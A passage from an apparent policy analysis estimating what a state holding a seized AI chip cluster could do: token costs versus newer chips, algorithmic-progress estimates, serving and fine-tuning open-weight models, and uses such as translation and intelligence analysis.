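A holder can also ease the memory shortage without new AI chips. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on one eight-chip B300 server with 512 active coding sessions. According to Nexithon Technologies, adding shared flash storage for the conversation cache raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60 percent of the prompt-reading work repeated calculations the server had already done. The storage also raised the share of successful requests that produced a first token within five seconds from 44 to 97 percent. WEKA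 has an interest in the result, but the mechanism is sound, and a state cut off from AI chips could probably still buy flash drives.

### Electricity and the cost of a free chip

The holder of a seized cluster paid nothing for its chips, so it only has to cover power and upkeep, while a competitor with newer chips also has to recover their purchase price. The holder might therefore produce tokens more cheaply, even on much slower hardware.

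The electricity cost of a million tokens is

power per chip (kW) × price per kWh × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

If a GB300 produces 2,500 tokens per second on an agentic job, Epoch AI's ratios imply about 1,300 for a B300 in an eight-chip server and 100 for an H100. The next table assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the rest of the data center draws as much power as the chips.

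| | H100 | B300, eight-chip server | GB300, 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 100 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Power, including the site | 1.4 kW | 2.8 kW | 2.8 kW |
| Electricity per million tokens | 3.9 kWh | 0.6 kWh | 0.3 kWh |
| Electricity cost per million tokens | 31 cents | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

If a GB300 costs $50,000, including its share of the rack, and runs continuously for five years, the purchase price adds $1.14 an hour, or about 13 cents per million tokens. The buyer's total is about 15 cents per million tokens, half of what the owner of a free H100 pays for electricity alone.

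This result depends on the 25-fold gap. The GB300 costs about $1.37 an hour in total, and the free H100 uses about 11 cents of electricity, so buying a GB300 is cheaper per token only if it produces more than 12 times as many tokens. It would not on a small model with short prompts, and the H100 would be cheaper. Cheap electricity raises the threshold, to 29 times at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Quilici and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated that, when running GLM 5.3 at a demanding 150 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's chips would produce cheaper tokens than AMD's MI355X even if AMD gave its chips away. The MI355X is about as old as Nvidia's B300, and the researchers blamed AMD's software for the gap. With AMD's own serving program, the MI355X produced cheaper tokens than Nvidia's GB300 rack at some other speeds.

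The reference cluster is in a much better position than a stock of H100s. Suppose a Rubin chip costs $100,000 with its share of the rack and draws 4 kilowatts including the site. Over five years, it would cost about $2.60 an hour to buy and run, while a seized B300 would use 22 cents of electricity an hour. Rubin would again have to produce about 12 times as many tokens per hour as the older chip to be cheaper per token. If the holder and the buyer of Rubins each also spent 10 cents an hour per chip on upkeep, or $35 million a year for the whole seized cluster, the threshold would fall to about eight times.

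Rubin's specifications suggest a roughly threefold advantage over a GB300, or nearly sixfold over a B300 in an eight-chip server. At either ratio, the seized chips would still produce cheaper tokens. Rubin's tokens would be cheaper on work where Nvidia's 30-fold figure applied. New chips also sit idle some of the time, which raises their purchase cost per token and further favors the seized chips, which were free.

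Low cost does not make up for limited capacity, however. The cluster's 112 megawatts could power about 28,000 Rubin chips. At three times the output of a GB300 each, they would produce about twice as much as the 40,000 seized chips could, even if the seized chips were in 72-chip racks. The holder's eight-chip servers would still be worth running on the job in the table as long as a million tokens were worth more to it than the roughly 7 cents they cost to produce, including upkeep.

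## How much better algorithms make up for older chips

A cluster that receives no new chips can still train better models each year and run them more efficiently, because researchers elsewhere keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. They improve model design, training procedures and, perhaps most of all, training data. The cluster's holder can adopt whatever they publish without buying hardware.

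### Effective compute

Effective compute combines these gains with the chips' arithmetic. With a constant yearly gain *m*, after *t* years

effective compute = physical compute × *m*^*t*

If this year's methods are twice as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year ago.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year at the frontier. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds down. A holder that cannot buy chips benefits only from better algorithms, so its effective compute grows at most threefold a year.

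Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why rising efficiency helps small developers without closing the gap to large ones. It has an access effect: a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware also got cheaper. It also has a performance effect, which lets a developer with a fixed budget build something better than before. The largest developers benefit from this too, so they reach each new capability first and have already moved on when smaller developers reach it.

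If methods improve threefold a year, repeating the reference cluster's first 90-day run two years after the seizure would take a ninth of the operations, or about 10 days. With the same improvement in methods, frontier runs that grow fivefold a year in physical compute would grow fifteenfold in effective compute. The table sets the cluster's first run and the 2025 frontier run each to 1, and includes 5 percent attrition.

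| End of year | Time to repeat the first run | Cluster's 90-day run, effective compute | Frontier run, effective compute | Frontier run ÷ cluster's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 90 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 32 days | 2.9 | 15 | 5 |
| 2027 | 11 days | 8.1 | 225 | 28 |
| 2028 | 4 days | 23 | 3,375 | 146 |

The threefold gain doesn't affect the last column because both sides receive it. The ratio depends only on the growth of frontier runs and the cluster's attrition. If frontier runs only doubled each year, as the few figures for 2026 suggest, the gap after three years would be ninefold.

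A 146-fold gap also probably matters less than it sounds, because capability rises much more slowly than compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Frontier models climbed 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper estimates that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, even if training compute stayed fixed. At 0.3 units a year, models trained on a frozen stock of chips would improve at a little over half the frontier's pace. By the paper's formula, a 146-fold gap in effective compute corresponds to about 0.84 units, or a year and a half of frontier progress.

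How much that lag matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. On such tasks, the leaders stop gaining and everyone else catches up. But in direct competition, even a small lead can decide the outcome.

The access effect also has no obvious lower limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, warns that if efficiency keeps rising, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. A seized cluster would reach any such fixed level of capability much sooner.

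### How fast methods improve

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from models whose release date, training compute and test scores they know or can guess. They can either find the least compute that reached a given score at each date and measure how quickly that amount falls, or fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Both approaches rely on small samples, because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy.

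The usual threefold figure comes from a 2024 study that Ho and Besiroglu summarize in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Its statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who worked on the study, now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Correcting it could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

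Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama families, whose members share a training recipe, to measure how much capability extra compute adds by itself. They credited the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. Their central estimate of the gain from better methods is sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on which family they use. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, which the researchers find suspicious.

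Ho's own best guess in 2026 was tenfold, though he cautioned that the number could easily change. It includes post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Most studies capture post-training poorly.

The highest estimates concern catching up with a capability that someone has already reached. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher put the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less.

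The holder of a frozen stock of chips would nevertheless be catching up, and could use distillation as a shortcut. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. However, distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can bring the holder closer to the frontier but not past it.

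*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found a similar difference between leading the field and following it. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, where training runs had grown about 5,000-fold. But among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. Methods shared across the field accounted for a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.5-fold a year.

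| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, from Ho and Besiroglu | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64×, after a later update |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho's guess, from Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, from MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 16–60× | – |
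| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across developers | about 3.5× | – |

Other summaries fall in the lower part of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Threefold is therefore a cautious assumption for the field, though it could be too high for a holder that never enlarges its training runs.

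How long the holder waits depends a good deal on how fast algorithms improve. If frontier runs grow fivefold in 2026 and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 90-day run on the cluster would match the frontier run at the end of 2026 in August 2028. With a twofold yearly gain, it would match that run in August 2029, and with a tenfold gain, in September 2027.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

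Some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without individual innovations, and the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than 100-fold.

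Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. LSTMs, which were common language models before 2017, process text one piece at a time, while Transformers, the design behind today's models, process many pieces in parallel. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, which takes more compute to reach. The researchers extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, a typical large compute budget in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explained 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

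This would hurt the holder of a frozen stock. A developer that trains bigger models every year gets more out of the same method each time, and the usual estimates count that increase as algorithmic progress. The holder's runs stay the same size, so it gains from each method only once. If half of the threefold annual gain (on a logarithmic scale) depended on growing runs, the holder would get only 1.7-fold a year. Repeating its first run after two years would then take 30 days instead of 10, before attrition. Algorithmic progress would also no longer cancel out of the comparison with the frontier, so the gap would widen faster than in the table.

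But the reference cluster is large enough to get most of the benefit from existing methods. Its first 90-day run would use about 40,000 times the 2023 budget in that extrapolation. The cluster would not benefit from future methods that help only in runs several times larger than its own.

The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. Ho finds their argument plausible but notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this improvement more easily.

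An experiment on public data supports him, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of published recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the largest budget, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlapped, and together they improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year. A holder could download all of this material. But large models can learn from messier text, so careful filtering may help them less. The experiment also did not cover the synthetic data that laboratories now produce for themselves.

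### Cheaper answers of the same quality

Efficiency gains have also lowered the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* finds that the price per token for a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and level. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The steepest declines were all recent at the time, and Epoch AI doubted they would last.

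These figures overstate what the holder of fixed chips would gain. They measure price per token, but newer models that reason at length before answering often use many more tokens. Prices also fall when vendors buy better chips or accept lower profits, neither of which improves a seized cluster.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for these problems. They calculated the full cost of running each model through a benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for high margins because many companies can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports this result as 3.22-fold,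 with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

If the overall decline is 5- to 10-fold and software and better models account for a threefold decline, hardware and competition together account for roughly another 1.7- to 3.3-fold. The cluster's holder would get the threefold gain from software and better models. With 5 percent annual attrition, the number of answers of a given quality that the cluster could produce would grow about 2.9-fold each year, reaching 23 times the original number after three years, even as its share of world compute fell to 0.03 percent.

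Part of this gain comes from models that need fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an example from Epoch AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on a set of university-level math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting reached the same score with 5 million. How many operations this saved is unknown, because a larger model does more work per token and OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

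A holder that always wants to run the best available model would instead get less done each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. On fixed hardware, the number of such tasks the cluster can complete in a day would fall by at least the same factor. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the expense is temporary because the price of any given capability soon drops. The holder could wait for that drop, but by then others would have had the capability for some time.

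### Faster software on unchanged chips

Part of the threefold gain comes from programs that make better use of the same hardware. The largest measured speed-ups come soon after a chip's release. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that Nvidia and Nebius raised the per-chip output of GB300 racks running DeepSeek R1 by a factor of 2.77 in six months. Lambda, a cloud company, gained only 9 percent on B200 servers over a similar period.

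In speculative decoding, a widely used technique, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model doesn't need a separate step for each correct prediction. Nvidia reported that the technique raised the output of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on unchanged chips from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per second per GPU, at 100 tokens per second per user.

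Gains from better software shrink as it approaches the hardware's physical limits. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the output of B200s running DeepSeek R1 had doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. The older H200 had not improved in one common setup, because it was already close to its theoretical peak. On gpt-oss-120b, however, newer versions of the open-source program vLLM sped up both the H200's generation (Hopper) and the B200's (Blackwell).

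The reference cluster's B300s were still new when the state seized them, so the holder could expect most of its software gains in the first year or two. After that, improvement would have to come mainly from better models. Training seems to have less room for software that runs the same operations faster. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations, and running the operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

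### Methods the holder cannot get or use

The holder gets these gains only if it can learn the new methods, and the leading laboratories publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. They conclude that advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. A state that has just seized a foreign company's data center would struggle to hire those employees.

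Mertens and colleagues give some idea of how much efficiency developers can lose when others keep their training methods secret. After accounting for compute and release date, they found that Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure comes largely from small models, so it does not mean that Microsoft could train a frontier model with a sixtieth of the compute. Even within one company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others, so good training methods are apparently hard to repeat.

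Inventing substitutes for undisclosed methods would take compute the holder can barely spare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review that found the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Open-weight models ease the problem because the holder can run them even if their training methods are undisclosed.

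Other improvements are public but do not suit older chips. Programmers write kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a calculation, for a particular generation of chips, and they concentrate on the newest. Number formats limit older chips more firmly. Patel and colleagues measured an advantage of up to 65-fold for the GB300 rack over the H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100-fold when the GB300 switched to 4-bit numbers, which the H100's arithmetic units cannot process directly. The seized B300s can process 4-bit numbers directly, so they could use models and kernels built for that format until developers moved to one that only newer chips support.

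## Running and adapting open-weight models on a fixed fleet

Whenever a developer publishes a better open-weight model, the holder can download it and run it on the chips it already has. Memory determines how many copies fit, and measured speeds give a rough idea of how many people those copies could serve.

### From memory to copies of a model

A server needs memory for both the parameters and the key-value cache:

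memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × cache per conversation

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 TB. Thirteen 80 GB H100s have just enough memory for it, but H100 servers usually contain eight chips, so in practice the model needs two servers. One server with eight B300s has 2.3 TB, which leaves 1.3 TB for conversations. The reference cluster has 5,000 such servers, so it could run 5,000 copies. At 4 bits per parameter, two copies would fit on each server.

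The largest open models have outgrown this example. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* puts the download at about 1.56 TB, slightly more than the 1,536 GB of memory in an eight-chip B200 server. The hardware vendor OpenZeka has run the model on one B300 server. A seized cluster of B200s would have needed two servers per copy, despite having almost the same H100e rating as a cluster of B300s.

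K3's design keeps the cache small. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, only 24 of its 93 layers store something for every token of a conversation. Each of those layers stores 576 numbers per token, so with an 8-bit cache the model needs

24 × 576 × 1 byte ≈ 14 KB per token,

or 1.2 GB for a coding agent with an 88,000-token history. The other 69 layers keep a summary of fixed size, about 0.2 GB per conversation. If the server uses 95 percent of its memory, about 630 GB remains after loading the model, enough for roughly 400 such conversations. A simple setup that copies the cache to all eight chips would hold only about 60.

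### Tokens per day and simultaneous users

Memory sets an upper limit on the number of conversations, but the chips may be too slow to serve them all at a comfortable speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* reports 3,504 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters. The figure includes the prompt, and the test used 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, so only a ninth of the total, about 390 tokens per second, is new text. For the whole cluster,

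40,000 chips × 390 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 trillion output tokens per day.

The cluster would also process nearly 11 trillion tokens of input. It could answer about 310,000 people at once, at 50 tokens per second each. In a country of 10 million, that output would come to about 100,000 words per person per day.

Agents use far more compute per result because they reread long histories. On recorded coding sessions, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip at the same speed for each user, but nearly all of these are input tokens already in the server's cache. If output is about 1/200 of the total, as in that benchmark's typical session, the cluster would produce about 100 billion new tokens a day. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* lists about 10 live sessions at this speed. It does not give the number of chips, but K3 needs a full B300 server,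 so the cluster could run at most about 50,000 such agents. This limit falls to about 30,000 at 100 tokens per second per user and about 10,000 at 150.

The cluster can serve far more people with smaller models. Qwen4-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 35 billion main parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them per token. According to Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (2026), a lookup table for short word sequences contains another 20.5 billion. At 8 bits the whole model needs about 56 GB, so every chip in the cluster could hold its own copy. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that one H200 produced about 2,660 tokens per second for 64 simultaneous requests.

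| | Kimi K3, coding agents | Kimi K2.6, chat | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s per copy | 8 | 4 at 4 bits, 8 at 8 bits | 1 |
| Copies on the cluster | 5,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 40,000 |
| Output tokens per day | about 100 billion | 1.3 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Simultaneous use | up to 50,000 agents | 310,000 answers | 2.6 million answers |

The last column assumes that a B300 performs no better than the older H200, so its figures are probably too low. Nvidia's figure for the mid-sized gpt-oss-120b, which also fits on one chip, was 10,000 tokens per second before the company added speculative decoding. At that rate the cluster would produce 35 trillion tokens a day.

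These totals assume well-tuned software and steady demand. Lambda got only 298 output tokens per second from sixteen B200s running K3 with 32 simultaneous requests. At that rate, 40,000 chips would produce 64 billion tokens a day, about a twentieth of the K2.6 figure. An inexperienced operator could easily get similar results, though a test with so few requests doesn't show the hardware's limit. Demand also falls at night, leaving chips idle unless the holder has batch jobs to run.

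Attrition reduces the totals slowly. Each of the roughly 3,870 complete servers left after five years could still run a trillion-parameter model.

### How good open models are

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

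Individual open-weight models can be further behind than the average. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between a closed model reaching a score on Artificial Analysis's index and an open model matching it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, lagged by 3.4 months, and earlier open models lagged by 2.2 to 9.8 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

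Public benchmarks probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Part of the difference may come from the outside companies that hosted the open models for the private tests, since faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. A state running its own copies could introduce similar faults.

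The usual estimate of open models' lag is longer for cyber work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's testing center, found GLM-5.2 about as capable in cyber work as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its full assessment still rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models.

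Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the general gap since then. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI had ranked Astra first on its own index the month before. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The table lists some of the main open models of 2026.

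| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | MIT |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | modified MIT |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | MIT |
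| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion, plus lookup table | 3.8 billion | Apache 2.0 |

K3.1 Pro is an upgraded K3 with about 3 trillion parameters. American companies also release large models. Raschka's *Blog and Notes* lists Thinking Machines Lab's 975-billion-parameter Inkling in July 2026 and Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo in December.

The MIT and Apache licenses allow almost any use. Moonshot's license for K3 is stricter. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026), a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. A government running K3 for its own ministries would not be selling access, and a state that had just seized a data center might ignore the license anyway.

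### Why the cluster stays useful without frontier training

When the holder imports open-weight models, what the cluster can do doesn't depend much on what it can train. The holder stays about as far behind the best closed models as open developers do, no matter how small its share of world compute becomes. Upgrading takes little effort, since Kimi K3 downloads in about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

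Using an open-weight model mainly saves the holder research work. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, the leading open model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the reference cluster could perform in 23 hours at 35 percent utilization and 8-bit precision. The holder could not easily reproduce the data, failed experiments and engineering behind the run, but it benefits from them for free by using the weights.

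In exchange, the holder accepts the developer's choices about which languages the model knows well, which requests it refuses and what its training data leaves out. Fine-tuning can change some of this.

### Three ways to adapt a model

In full fine-tuning, the holder continues training the model on its own examples and updates every parameter. The chips then have to store much more than the model. A common method keeps a 16-bit working copy of each parameter (2 bytes), its gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment (2 bytes), a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (8 bytes). The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Seven B300 servers have just enough memory for this, and ten would leave room for intermediate results.

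The arithmetic is modest by comparison. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For a billion tokens of ministry documents and a model like Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion active parameters,

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Ten B300 servers running at a quarter of their 16-bit peak would finish in about an hour.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of parameters, LoRA replaces it with

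*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. The rank *r* is the width of *B* and the height of *A*. For a table with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, full fine-tuning updates 51 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter has 2 × 7,168 × 32, or about 459,000, less than 1 percent as many. Only those need gradients and running averages, so a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form and its adapter fit on one B300 server. The saving in arithmetic is smaller, about a third, because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

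The holder could keep one copy of the base model on a server and load a different adapter for each ministry. Adapters still work well on recent models. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model strong results on coding-agent benchmarks. But an adapter has limited room for new knowledge, so full fine-tuning is usually better for teaching a model a language it barely knows.

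Reinforcement learning needs no model answers to copy. In the version that DeepSeek made popular, training compares the scores of a group of attempts at the same problem and makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so the base model must already solve some of the problems some of the time. The holder also needs reliable scoring, which is easy for mathematics and software but hard for political analysis.

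Reinforcement learning usually takes the most hardware of the three. Some servers hold the copy being trained, which takes up to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while others run ordinary inference copies to generate attempts at problems. Generation can take most of the time, because each attempt at a hard problem can require tens of thousands of tokens.

| Method, on a trillion-parameter model | Memory | B300 servers | Arithmetic per training token |
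|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 TB, plus intermediate results | about 10 | 6 operations per active parameter |
| LoRA | 0.5–1 TB, plus the adapter | 1 | about 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, all parameters | 16 TB, plus 0.5–1 TB per inference copy | 15 or more | 6, plus 2 for generating the token |

### What fine-tuning projects have taken

Three projects from 2025 published enough detail to compare them with the reference cluster. All three reported scores on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest for American high-school students.

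For the smallest, s1, a group led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a stronger Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score rose from 27 to 57 percent, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its 671-billion-parameter V3, whose weights were already public. The experiment, called R1-Zero, used 512 H800s for 198 hours. The model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without training on any worked solutions. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's methods in its better-known R1 model.

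The American company Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from a 106-billion-parameter base model that Z.ai had released. Fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and the accompanying experiments used 512 H200s for about two months. INTELLECT-3 scored about 91 percent on the contest, ahead of Z.ai's own fine-tuned version of the same base model.

| Project | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | B300s needed to match the time |
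|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 16 H100s | 26 minutes | 7 | 7 |
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 198 hours | 101,000 | 205 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s | about 2 months | about 740,000 | 205 |

The last column converts the chips by arithmetic speed. By that measure, even INTELLECT-3 would have occupied only 0.5 percent of the reference cluster. Mathematics suits these methods especially well because a program can check the answers, so a ministry should expect smaller gains on most of its own work.

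Developers are also getting more out of this stage of training. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same base model. Z.ai did not say how many chips it used, but its result suggests that a holder with good tasks and graders could improve a model well after its release.

Suppose the holder wants to train Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning to maintain government software, with automatic tests as the grader. It sets aside 400 B300s, 1 percent of the cluster. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training copy needs 45 TB, which fits on 25 of the 50 servers. The other 25 servers each run a copy of K3 that writes attempted solutions. The 400 chips equal 1,000 H100e, so they could match R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours in about 101 hours. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, which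 lengthens the project to

101 × 104 ÷ 37 ≈ 285 hours, or 12 days.

Software as good as DeepSeek's would be hard to set up, so a first training run might take several times as long. Using more of the cluster would help only up to a point, because each round of training has to wait for the model's attempts to finish. If the longest attempts ran to 60,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, a round would take at least 20 minutes, and 600 rounds would take more than eight days. Developers shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then trains on slightly outdated answers.

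The cluster has enough compute for dozens of these projects at once. A state is more likely to run short of engineers and of tasks that a program can score.

### What a state would use the models for

Administration and translation mostly depend on how much text the fleet can produce, since they don't need the best model and most of the work can run overnight. Translating a state archive of 10 million pages, at 500 words each, would produce about 6.7 billion tokens. At the speed measured for Qwen4-35B-A3B on an H200, about 30 chips could generate that in a day. Model quality matters more for languages with little text online, where fine-tuning on the state's own documents should help most.

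Intelligence analysis involves sorting material such as intercepted messages and foreign news, then judging what a rival government intends. The cluster has ample capacity for the sorting. If 50 million people each wrote 2,000 words a day, they would produce about 130 billion tokens, just over 1 percent of what the cluster could read in a day with Kimi K2.6. A government could therefore read everything its citizens wrote without running short of computing power. Judging a rival's intentions depends on the quality of the analysis, and producing many mediocre assessments does not make up for the lack of a good one.

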